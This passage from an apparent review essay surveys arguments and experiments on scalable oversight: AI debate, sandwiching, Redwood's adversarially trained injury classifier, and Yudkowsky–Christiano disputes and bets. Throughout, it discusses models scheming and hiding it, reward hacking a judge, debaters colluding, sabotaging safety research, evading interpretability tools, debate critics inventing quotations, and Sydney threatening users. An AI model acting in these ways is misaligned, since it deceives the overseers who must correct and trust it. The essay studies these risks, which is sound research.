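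Whether the result of Wells and colleagues counts as a success depends on the measure. A judge whose rulings track the truth less and less is a sign of reward hacking, by the definition that Kenton and colleagues use. But if only the solver's answers matter, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest, debate still succeeded. Someone who had not chosen between these measures beforehand could report the same experiment as a success or a failure.

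### What would have been a negative result

Kenton and colleagues call their findings "a positive update on the feasibility of debate". The clearest negative result would have been for accuracy to peak and then fall with a critic, as it did without one. Their early runs went at least that badly, and they responded by limiting the critic's words. This change was reasonable, since the 2018 proposal also called for short statements. But the success depended on tuning, so a reader who would have dismissed the collapse as a tuning problem should also be cautious about the success.

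They don't say in their paper what outcome would have lowered their confidence, but they do report one hypothesis that could have failed, that extra rounds would help more when the judge was weaker. To test it, they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting the solver reply to the critique improved both the rulings and the solver's accuracy, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. They hypothesized a direction for the effect but gave no size or probability.

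The studies of judging don't set a threshold for failure either. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 participants. That number determines how large an effect they could detect, but not what they would conclude if they found none. Michael's remarks in 2024 come closer, because he named the kind of result he wanted before anyone had it, but he gave no figure and didn't say how he would interpret a failure.

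Arcadia Alignment did say what a failure would mean. It started with tasks whose answers it could check because, if debate training doesn't help there, "it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones", meaning tasks without a clear right answer. Arcadia published this reasoning alongside its results and set no minimum improvement, but the reasoning implies that failure on checkable tasks should change minds more than success.

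A sceptic who expected debate to pass a mathematics test whether or not it works on fuzzy tasks can therefore reasonably give little weight to Kenton and colleagues' success. That sceptic should also say whether an unrecoverable collapse would have changed their mind, and no leading theorist seems to have done so before the experiment.

### What competition mathematics leaves open

The judge could solve two thirds of the problems without help, and its design and training were similar to the solver's. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between people and a superhuman system might cause different kinds of failure. Their experiment with the weaker judge hints at the effect of a larger gap. With one critique per solution, the weaker judge's rulings were much less robust than the normal judge's. When the solver could also reply, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal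 judge had been with one critique. This supports the idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge, at least when the judge is only one step weaker. But critics facing the weaker judge invented quotations, and solvers responded with capital letters and accusations.

This setting is also a weak test of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the error, because competition problems have a single final answer and usually a fairly short solution. The task was harder than debate needs to be in one respect, though, because the judge ruled on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Even after finding a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

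Theorists also worry that two AI debaters might cooperate against the judge. In this experiment, one model played both debaters, although training rewarded each at the other's expense. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate works only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that misaligned systems could easily collude. They plan to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that discourages it. A large part of the theorists' doubt is about whether developers will have such a model to start with. This experiment began with one, so it did not test this.

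Kenton and colleagues tested a solver whose prompt told it to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and the solver ended up about as accurate as usual. They describe this as a relatively mild test and leave to later work the case where a model has learned its misalignment in training. A model that is only following a prompt has no goal of its own that conflicts with learning to solve the problem.

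Much like the theorists, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They think debate can prevent it. To test whether debate still works on fuzzy tasks, they suggest training with small models and using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. This would catch errors that the more powerful model can recognize, but not those it shares with the judge.

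## Whether any result from weaker systems can count: exchanges of 2021 and 2025

All the experiments described so far, including the debate experiments, used models that could do little harm if oversight failed. Some theorists think results from such models, whatever they show, are almost worthless as evidence about dangerous systems. Researchers argued about this in public in 2021 and again in 2025, and a few said what would change their minds.

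### The case against learning from safe systems

In September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from invited participants, most of them anonymous. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called most alignment research "mostly fake or pointless or predictable" and said he learned nothing from it that he couldn't have told people before they wrote the paper. He thought researchers chose projects they knew would succeed, because they needed something to publish.

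One participant proposed scalable oversight, meaning that AI would help human reviewers with every task they can already check. Yudkowsky had seen no plausible account of how thoughts that people can oversee would add up to powerful outputs that they can't oversee but can still trust. His example of such an output was a design for molecular machines. The participant suggested that people could check the arguments for the design instead. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to fool the people checking, so they would need a reason to trust it before they read its arguments.

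He explained his distrust of training on weak systems with an example from arithmetic. If people trained a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, then made it far more capable without further training, he expected it to work out that the answer is 4, because the general reasoning that makes it competent would override the narrow training. He thought training against manipulating people would fail in the same way. The weak AI would stop trying the kinds of manipulation that people can detect, and the superhuman version would find kinds they can't. Nobody could then label the bad output and retrain the system, because the output would have killed them.

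If this is right, a weak system will pass its tests whether or not the method is sound, so passing is weak evidence for the method. The argument assumes that manipulation follows from general competence, much as the answer to a sum follows from the rules of arithmetic. Another participant disputed this, saying that whether an AI manipulates depends on its goals and that designers would probably catch such a fault earlier.

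### Steinhardt's offer to bet

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, joined the discussion after MIRI published the transcript. He agreed that it was unfair to say MIRI hates all experiments, but he thought MIRI disagreed with most machine learning researchers about how much experiments can teach. He predicted that a typical MIRI researcher would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would, and usually so much less that the experiment wouldn't seem worth doing. He also expected that he and MIRI would find a few results about equally informative, and that MIRI would value some much more than he did. He offered to bet on these predictions, or to pick candidate experiments to clarify the disagreement.

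Nobody seems to have taken up the offer. Each side could have rated a list of planned experiments in an afternoon, and any that both rated highly would have been good ones to run.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he would make the same prediction. He was less sure that the prediction had much to do with experiments, because MIRI might be just as pessimistic about other people's theoretical work. Steinhardt answered that he was more pessimistic than MIRI about one of MIRI's theoretical programmes, though he admitted that the people who work on a programme will naturally be the ones who believe in it.

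Bensinger explained the gap with an imagined conversation that shows why a theorist as confident as Yudkowsky would find nearly every experiment either predictable or irrelevant. Yudkowsky predicts outcome X, and X happens. Another researcher tells him the experiment was still useful, because it confirmed his intuition and should make him more confident. Yudkowsky replies, "I was already more than confident enough." When he can't predict an outcome, he says the experiment is irrelevant, because there are strong reasons to think its lesson won't carry over to much more advanced AI.

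The first half of this argument is consistent, but it considers only the theorist. Suppose he gives X a 95% chance and his critics give it 50%. If X happens, onlookers should multiply the odds that he understands such systems better than his critics by 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9. If X doesn't happen, they should divide those odds by ten. Ten correct predictions about independent experiments would multiply the odds by about 600, and nine correct with one wrong by about 32. Provided he published the predictions beforehand, such a record would be a reason to take his model of AI more seriously, though it would not show that he is right about superintelligence.

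Rohin Shah doubted that experiments are as predictable as they look. Among his own AI papers, he found only two where he could have predicted the results of the first algorithm he tried, and he wasn't certain about one of those. Finished papers look predictable, he argued, because researchers usually publish what worked and readers learn from the introduction what to expect. He also recalled showing an audience some results that confused him. Several people, at least one of them from MIRI, explained why he should have expected them. He later traced the results to a formula that was very unreliable in his setting. When he replaced it, the results matched his original expectations.

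### Do larger models cope better with unfamiliar data?

Steinhardt offered this question as a counterexample to Bensinger's argument. He thought machine learning researchers would have split on the answer, and he had wrongly predicted that larger models would do worse. He also found the result informative, because neural networks turned out to generalize better without special help than he had thought. He expected the trend to reverse eventually, which gave researchers something else to look for.

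Yudkowsky replied that neither answer was clearly relevant to alignment. A generally intelligent AI will, more or less by definition, apply its abilities well in new situations. He worried that its alignment would carry over less well than its abilities. If larger models had generalized worse, advanced AI might have taken longer to arrive, but he considered the date unpredictable either way.

His distinction is fair, since accuracy on unfamiliar data mostly measures ability. But it also suggests a relevant experiment, in which researchers would give the same safety training to models of increasing size and measure how far the models' abilities and their good behaviour each carry over to new situations. A gap that widened with size would support him. Clymer and colleagues found weak evidence of such a gap in 2023, when larger models did better on examples that were merely distant from their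 training but no better on examples designed to expose mistakes. The 2026 finding that a model behaved better after learning to advise other people is some evidence against his view. Yudkowsky could object that none of these models was capable enough to hide what it would do with real power. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns concealment, while his reply to Steinhardt was about generalization.

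### The experiment that interested Yudkowsky

One project that did interest Yudkowsky was at Redwood Research, a nonprofit then a few months old, which was training a model to keep injuries out of stories. A participant in the September chat had described Redwood's purpose as running the experiments that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky all thought were obviously valuable. Yudkowsky wanted to know what the model would have learned in place of nonviolence, which researchers might discover by testing it on unfamiliar text. If the project worked, he thought they could try the same with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and might then see the first faint signs of the breakdowns he expected.

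When someone asked whether he hoped for a safe analogue of the real problem, he said only that the project might shed light on small pieces of it. He thought nothing analogous to the full problem appears "until you are just about ready to die".

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Redwood built. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. Contractors then wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, using a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's estimate. The researchers retrained the classifier on these passages, a method called adversarial training. People could easily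 judge every sentence, so this tested reliability more than oversight.

Without the filter, about 2.4% of the proposed sentences contained a new injury. Even the original classifier cut this to about 0.003% when its threshold was strict enough to reject a third of all proposals, though that estimate is based on only two failures. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to that rate, but it did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the conference version of the paper, reports that contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure after the training, up from 13.

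Redwood Research had aimed to build a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. Daniel Ziegler admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project had fallen well short of this and that the first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had taken about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

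The team suspected, but did not establish, that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' passages. If so, this would partly answer Yudkowsky's question. The classifier may have learned to reject ordinary descriptions of injuries and text that looked like a contractor's attack, which together still leave out many injuries.

Redwood Research also did not consider the outcome a clean negative result. The models were small, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, so simple tricks kept working. The task also had a deeper flaw, because a classifier that fails to understand a sentence will miss an injury even if it is perfectly aligned. A bigger model would fix that without teaching researchers much about alignment. Ziegler's team wanted future tasks in which only a capable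 model can cause the bad outcome, such as writing a vivid description of an injury. A model able to do that should also be able to learn not to, which the team gave as one of its core reasons for optimism.

People in both camps had wanted this experiment, which had a clear target and missed it. The team concluded that robustness would not come easily to people who make many mistakes, but that the result gave little evidence about what better work on more tractable tasks could achieve. Yudkowsky does not appear to have said whether he learned what he wanted to know from it.

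### A long road or a single gap

The argument resumed in 2025 around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They divide AI development into a period before an AI could kill everyone, when people can still change its goals, and a period after, when it must never try because it would succeed. They say people can learn a lot in the first period, as rocket engineers do before a launch, but must still get safely from the first to the second.

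Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought this ignored too much evidence. He expected many stages between an AI that leaks private data and one that kills everyone, during which researchers could see which alignment methods kept working as models improved. He did not believe that a method would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run, as happens in the book's fictional scenario.

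A defender of the book replied that Barak was using other problems to predict a separate one, whether a model will try to take over once it is smart enough. Researchers can test some of those other problems today, such as whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules or whether it keeps its goals. The defender said somebody has to argue that methods developed for them will carry over to the takeover problem. Barak answered that there is no single day when that problem arrives. He sees a series of problems in which people use everything they have learned so far to predict the next one. He found it implausible that one generation of models would begin to act covertly, care only about taking over, and wait for a later generation to do it. If covert tendencies grow, he expects them to grow gradually, and people to notice.

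Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood described how people might fail to notice. If models can reliably hide scheming at a capability level far below the one at which they could take over, researchers can study only the schemers too weak to hide reliably, but their methods have to work all the way up to the takeover level. These weaker schemers may also be a poor guide to the rest, because they are the ones that can't avoid detection. And if scheming seemed to disappear after a new kind of training in a model just below the level where hiding becomes reliable, nobody could be sure whether the training had removed it or had made the model slightly better at hiding it.

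Greenblatt called this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and broadly agreed with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance. Barak accepted that scheming is among the hardest things to study, and said the lesson might be that it gets worse with scale. One way to look for X would be to deliberately train models of several sizes to scheme, then measure how many of them an independent team catches. A sharp drop in the number caught between two sizes would count against Barak's view, although deliberately trained schemers may be easier to catch than natural ones.

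### How many safeguards have to survive?

Shortly before the book appeared, Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon that people raise in their city. However slowly it grows, they have to learn to control it while it is small and correctly predict how it will behave once it can burn the city down. Shlegeris agreed that the situations before and after AI becomes that dangerous differ, but pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so what matters is whether the differences affect the method.

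He thought AIs might start plotting at a very different level of capability from the one at which they could win. If plotting starts much later, people will have help with alignment from AIs that are more capable than humans but not yet plotting. If it starts much earlier, people can study the plotting and try out remedies while the AIs are still too weak to succeed.

Yudkowsky replied with a rough example in which two dozen things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of 12 and produce another six in the laboratory, which leaves six they didn't foresee. Two thirds of their solutions still work after those six changes, but the other third fail, and everyone dies. Another commenter objected that this depends on how the solutions are combined. If any one of several monitors is enough to expose a malicious AI, it is fine for a third of them to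 fail.

It matters a great deal whether every safeguard must survive or only one. If six independent safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of surviving, the chance that all six survive is (2/3)<sup>6</sup>, or about 9%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/3)<sup>6</sup>, or 99.9%. If the safeguards tend to fail together, for instance because they share a blind spot, both figures move towards 67%. Researchers could measure how often safeguards fail together on existing models, and whether this becomes more common as models improve.

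### From one generation to the next

In late 2025, Hubinger argued in an essay that alignment was still hard and unsolved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a more optimistic alignment researcher, responded that each aligned model, starting with Claude 3 Opus, can help people align the next. Garriga-Alonso took the 2022 sandwiching experiment as evidence that this works.

One reader thought the experiment provided little evidence about that step, because people and the model had been good at different things, an advantage that will disappear once AIs are better at everything. Gabriel Recchia, whose reanalysis had suggested the same thing, agreed. The reader was more impressed that people with the model beat people without it, since they must have gained knowledge from the model. But, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, the model may only have been drawing on what human experts had already written.

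Garriga-Alonso maintained that people would still benefit, but conceded that a proper test might have to wait for superhuman models, or use a weak model and a less weak one. He suggested that Claude 3 Opus might now serve as the weak model. A series of handovers from one model to the next would be much more informative than a single handover. If each has a 95% chance of preserving the previous model's good behaviour, the chance that ten in a row all preserve it is only about 60%, and one success is very weak evidence of whether the chance per handover is 95% or 99%.

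Hubinger called this the main plan and gave it a reasonable chance of working, but he doubted that the steps would stay small. He described progress as exponential, with the gap between successive models growing. Another researcher asked what units he was using. Ratings from head-to-head comparisons and an index of benchmark scores both rise in roughly a straight line, so by those measures the steps are not getting bigger. Hubinger put more weight on revenue and the length of tasks AIs can complete, which both grow exponentially.

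For this dispute, the best unit for measuring the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees is the one that best predicts how often overseers fail. Engels and colleagues related success in oversight games to rating gaps, and success could be related to task length in the same way. If failures depend on the rating gap and that gap stays constant, earlier handovers are a fair sample of later ones. Otherwise, each success will have come from an easier case than the one that follows it.

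### What they said would move them

Yudkowsky asked Shlegeris how many new kinds of failure he would need to see before he expected more of them. Shlegeris mentioned two surprising discoveries, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In the first, training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the second, a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. If something as strange as these appeared with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, and researchers couldn't find it when they went back to weaker models, he would start to expect it at every further increase. He didn't think this had happened so far.

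Yudkowsky cared about how often people had failed to anticipate problems, and considered it irrelevant whether they could have found them earlier. A single list of surprising failures could address both questions. For each failure, someone could record whether anyone had publicly predicted it and whether weaker models show it too. If many of the failures were unpredicted and also occur in weaker models, that would support both Yudkowsky's point about foresight and Shlegeris's point about experiments.

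Garriga-Alonso named several claims that would be "bad news for my current view" if they were false. One was that people can keep checking each new generation of models with less and less effort, without the models' values drifting. Another was that if models that seem aligned produce false safety research, their reasoning will show signs of it. He also made a less central bet that developers can train models against tools that read the models' internal states without teaching the models to evade those tools. Researchers can test this last claim now. Hubinger worried most about a model that sabotages safety research so that its successor shares its values, and he doubted that such a model would need to spell out much of the sabotage in its reasoning.

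A result that would reassure the theorists is harder to find. Barak complained that anyone who expects an unknown breakthrough to make current alignment methods useless is "essentially saying that no evidence can update you". His critic denied this and cited existing evidence, but that evidence was against human feedback and against relying on models' written reasoning, so it supported pessimism. The critic understood Yudkowsky and Soares to want very good insight into models' internal workings, good governance and corrigibility on hard tasks, but wasn't sure they had ever spelled out their requirements. In the thread with Shlegeris, one participant said that a sudden, apparently amazing success at alignment would be no surprise, because a model might have worked out what people want to see.

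Anyone who expects this can learn little from any amount of good behaviour. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky had said that researchers who study models' internal workings could show him an interesting pattern in layer 47, but he needed to know whether the system was plotting to kill everyone. Experimenters could at least begin to address this by giving some models a hidden goal and asking a second team to identify which models have one, without relying on what the models say.

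## Why so few predictions were registered

The statements below come closest to registered predictions about scalable oversight. In each, someone named a possible result, or one they were aiming for, before knowing whether it would happen.

| Who and when | Result they named | Clear threshold? | Probability? | Experiment run? | Public change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2018 | Agents who live for a day jointly invent something none could learn alone | No | No | No | None |
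| Shah, 2018 | One puzzle takes over 50 times as long by relay as alone | Yes | No | Without that comparison | None |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Each statement still swings the judge late in a debate | No | No | Similar ones | Barnes and Christiano in 2020, over a different problem |
| Yudkowsky, March 2021 | Lay people approve answers that experts know are wrong | No | No | In part | None |
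| Wentworth, 2021 | Nobody solves sandwiching across subjects without major new ideas | No | 80% | Still open | None |
| Christiano, July 2021 | Honesty carries over to a kind of question left out of training | No | About 50% | Only related ones | None |
| Uesato, July 2021 | It doesn't carry over | No | Over 80% | Only related ones | None |
| Redwood Research, 2021 | A filter never misses an injury, as far as anyone can tell | Yes | No | Yes, and it missed some | The team, about its own early claims |
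| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | The findings never prove useful with existing models | No | No | Still open | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | People using a model are more accurate than the model alone | Yes | No | Yes, and they were less accurate | None |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Extra rounds help more when the judge is weaker | No | No | Yes, and they did | The team became more hopeful about debate |

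Three of these statements include a probability and three others include a clear threshold, but none has both. Everyone in the table who publicly changed their view did so because of experiments they had run themselves. Settling a dispute between two camps would require people to change their view because of someone else's experiment.

### Were the ideas too vague to test?

In 2021, Cotra worried that few people understood Christiano's ideas well enough to test them, and hoped he would soon propose experiments himself. Christiano proposed some four months later in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, but wrote that he knew of nobody planning to work on the question.

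In a November 2021 discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky blamed optimists in general, saying that their plans sound good only because they stay abstract. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, he said, optimists briefly imagine it supplying the recipe for molecular factories, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. He thought that anyone who described a single system in detail would see that it could not be both that powerful and that safe.

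Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had much the same complaint about Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can make world-changing plans to search for ways around obstacles, including ones people put in its way. Ngo couldn't tell whether this was a precise idea or an evocative metaphor, so he asked what it had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that people don't judge every kind of idea this way. Newton's theory of gravity led to the discovery of Neptune, but nobody trusts probability theory because of a bold prediction like that. He thought Ngo should ask instead how we know that real systems resemble the abstraction. That is reasonable, but experiments on real systems are one of the main ways to answer that question.

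Vagueness explains the top row of the table fairly well, since Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on what would count as blindly running a program. It explains the later rows less well, because by 2023 researchers had turned weak-to-strong training and debate into code that anyone could run. Burns and colleagues knew which models and tasks they would use, and could have published a forecast of the performance gap recovered (PGR) before they started.

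### When both sides expect the same result

In another 2021 transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky look for a test on which their predictions would differ. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 did a shallow kind of thinking that would not add up to science. Ngo suggested giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then asking that person and GPT-3 the same basic questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He thought a fair comparison would have the person read around 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more.

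Ngo then imagined a later model that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky said a model could do this by repeating arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. Ngo didn't find this unreasonable, but pointed out that it made tests on which their predictions differed harder to find.

The same thing probably happened with oversight. Shah and Wentworth disagreed about factored cognition, but both expected poor results from relay experiments. The table also has a counterexample, in which Christiano and Uesato found within a few comments that they disagreed considerably about the French experiment. Both were fairly hopeful about oversight or generalization, so their disagreement was not between the two camps, and nobody at MIRI added a number. Still, it suggests that people could find different predictions when they looked for them.

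Two people who expect the same result can still publish their prediction. If it turns out to be wrong, both learn something, and neither can later claim to have expected the actual result.

### Results that settle only part of the question

Some researchers have said that success at oversight would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael rejects the argument that debate would solve alignment by letting people ask a truthful model what to do. He thinks people who argue this way defend a modest claim about debate and then rely on a much bigger one.

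When Bensinger asked Nate Soares of MIRI which alignment results would impress him, Soares said it would be relatively impressive if researchers understood models well enough to predict the abilities and quirks of the next generation before running it. This is more specific than most of what theorists have said, and researchers could test it with every new model. But a sandwiching or debate experiment could succeed without anyone having that understanding.

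A result about one part of the problem can still matter a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks oversight will work only if four independent claims are all true, and gives each a 70% chance. The chance that all four are true is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%. Proving one claim raises this to 34%, and disproving one lowers it to zero. So it makes sense that few people promised to change their minds about oversight as a whole after one success. But they could still have predicted the narrow result, or said what they would conclude from a failure.

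### Safe without limit, or useful for a while

People also disagree about what oversight is for. In one online exchange, a safety researcher argued that its main benefit is making models more useful, because a model that exploits a flawed judge does worse work. The researcher doubted that models exploiting their judges would suddenly cause a catastrophe, since earlier models would do the same with less serious results. Another participant was more worried that bad training signals would make models more likely to scheme against people.

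In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, took a similar view to the researcher who emphasized usefulness. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely and help people prepare for what comes next, and he doesn't think developers should be trying to build one that people could trust with unlimited power. He thinks it might be fine if the next few generations are more capable but only about as reliable as present models. Yudkowsky worries about the moment when an AI could take over, because one failure then would be enough.

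These aims require very different thresholds. Suppose an overseer catches 99% of a system's harmful actions. That may be good enough for a company that loses a little money on each miss. But if one miss would be fatal and the system attempts 100 harmful actions, the chance of catching them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, about 37%. People with different aims could therefore reasonably disagree about whether 99% is a success.

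This is probably the best explanation for the missing thresholds, but it is mostly an inference, since people rarely explained why they had left one out. Christiano comes closest to confirming it. He set an ambitious standard for the French experiment because he wanted a method that works at any level of capability.

### Little reason to publish a number

None of this explains why so few people gave probabilities. It takes one sentence to say "60%", even if the experiment is narrow and the threshold is debatable. These people weren't generally reluctant to use numbers, either. In November 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky, with little preparation, that he gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving in 2024.

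Few predictions were registered probably because nobody asked for them. Researchers have little reason to volunteer a forecast, since a wrong one gives critics something to quote and a right one earns them little when papers are judged on their results. This is a guess about motives, as nobody in the table gave it as their reason, but some evidence supports it. In 2016, when the funder Open Philanthropy arranged for outside experts to review some of MIRI's papers, a member of MIRI emailed Open Philanthropy's program officer a series of predictions about how the review would go. Yudkowsky also wrote up his views on MIRI's research methods before the reviews. Theorists therefore did put their expectations in writing when a funder was involved, although these were about reviewers rather than experiments.

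A good forecast can also earn credit from an opponent. Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about them.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually made a bet, but it was about capabilities. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly gradually, especially in areas with many people working and a lot of money at stake. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely.

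In autumn 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from much less play than earlier ones. Yudkowsky said in the transcript that the result, if true, looked to him like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Christiano answered that few people had worked on the problem, so even a fourfold improvement in a year was not very surprising. Neither had made a prediction beforehand, so they could not settle whether the result should have surprised Christiano.

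In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano wished for some "before-end-of-days prediction" about how advanced AI would differ from other technologies. Later that autumn, he offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to find one that Christiano would have strong opinions about, because Christiano kept telling him that current conditions were too different from future ones. He added that his own view also led to few predictions, because he considered most of the future unpredictable.

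People still disagree about who was at fault. One defender said Yudkowsky had spent many hours looking for bets, and that his view makes the final outcome easier to predict than the path to it. A critic thought this was the opposite of being willing to make concrete predictions. Yudkowsky did name some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect any winnings before the world ended.

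Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and said that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff, in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, from 30% to 50%. The statements about oversight in the table are all less complete than this.

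He also calculated how much credit each of them would earn, treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log<sub>2</sub>(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log<sub>2</sub>(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

One bit doubles the odds an onlooker should give to Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. A commenter thought this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed. Another commenter suggested that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability even higher than 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, and he wished Yudkowsky had held the more contrarian view.

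Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The organisers certified only Google's result, because OpenAI had not entered the competition. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Even this bet's terms had been somewhat ambiguous. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year.

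The result was less informative than it sounds. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both models solved the five problems that were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and failed the sixth, which was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano had warned that the bet had little to do with their main disagreements, such as whether progress is gradual in crowded fields. By the time the bet was settled, one reader had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

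The Olympiad was still far easier to bet on than oversight. A jury chooses new problems every year and decides what earns a medal, so Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't have to invent a test. They also agreed about what a gold medal would mean, because a system that can't do the mathematics will hardly ever win one. Oversight tests are harder to interpret, since a method that would fail on a superhuman system might easily pass a test on a weak one. Two people can agree that lay judges were right 85% of the time and still disagree about whether the method would work on a superhuman system.

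### Updating on failures but not on successes

Carlsmith complained in his talk that some people want to "update hard on failures of alignment" but learn nothing from successes. His example was Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users in 2023. Many people took this as a sign that alignment would be hard. Carlsmith thought they should become more optimistic when later chatbots didn't behave this way. He also argued that if AIs are likely to develop alien goals and scheme to take over, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests, some AIs should have started reasoning that way by now. He hadn't seen this happen, which he counted as evidence against the book. He added that people should update toward the book's view if it started to happen.

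The best reply is that pessimists also expect good behaviour. In another discussion, one pessimist said they expected AI to look great "until it explodes". On this view, successes are only weak evidence. Carlsmith partly agrees, because he thinks a scheming model would try to mislead people about its later behaviour, so researchers need some other way to rule out scheming before they can rely on tests.

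But weak evidence still counts. Suppose a pessimist thinks each new model has a 95% chance of behaving well in testing if alignment is easy, and an 85% chance if it is hard. One failure then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 0.15 / 0.05, or 3, while one success divides them by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. The pessimist can therefore react much more strongly to Sydney than to any single well-behaved chatbot. Ten independent successes, however, would divide the odds by about three, enough to cancel out one failure.

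Carlsmith's complaint is fair when someone counts every failure as evidence for pessimism but never counts the accumulated successes against it. A pessimist who says beforehand that good behaviour is 85% likely even if alignment is hard doesn't deserve that complaint. Unless pessimists state such a number, nobody can tell which kind they are.

### Forecasts and preregistration in other fields

Machine learning researchers have experimented with preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers judged proposals before researchers ran the experiments. In psychology, where journals have done this for longer, far fewer papers appear to confirm their hypotheses when they are reviewed this way. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers confirmed their main hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted before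 the results existed. Researchers may choose this route for riskier ideas, so preregistration may not explain the whole gap. Still, Recchia and colleagues' two failed predictions would look less unusual if more oversight studies were preregistered.

Preregistration doesn't usually record what anyone other than the researchers expects. In 2019, the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in *Science* that researchers routinely collect forecasts of their results from other people. This would show how surprising a result was and make it easier to publish a finding of no effect if experts had expected a large one. In an earlier study, DellaVigna and Pope had asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. That is a good reason to ask many people to predict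 the result of an oversight experiment, rather than just one advocate from each side.

AI researchers already register predictions about capabilities. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* discusses forecasts made in 2022 of MATH and MMLU benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030. He could identify some bad forecasts early, because a forecast for 2024 is too low if the score has already passed it. Bowman and colleagues also used MMLU as one of their sandwiching tests in 2022. So there were public forecasts of how well models would do on MMLU, but apparently none of how well people would do with a model's help.

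Those forecasts came from a tournament in which people with opposing views about catastrophic risks tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including some about AI benchmarks, now have known answers.

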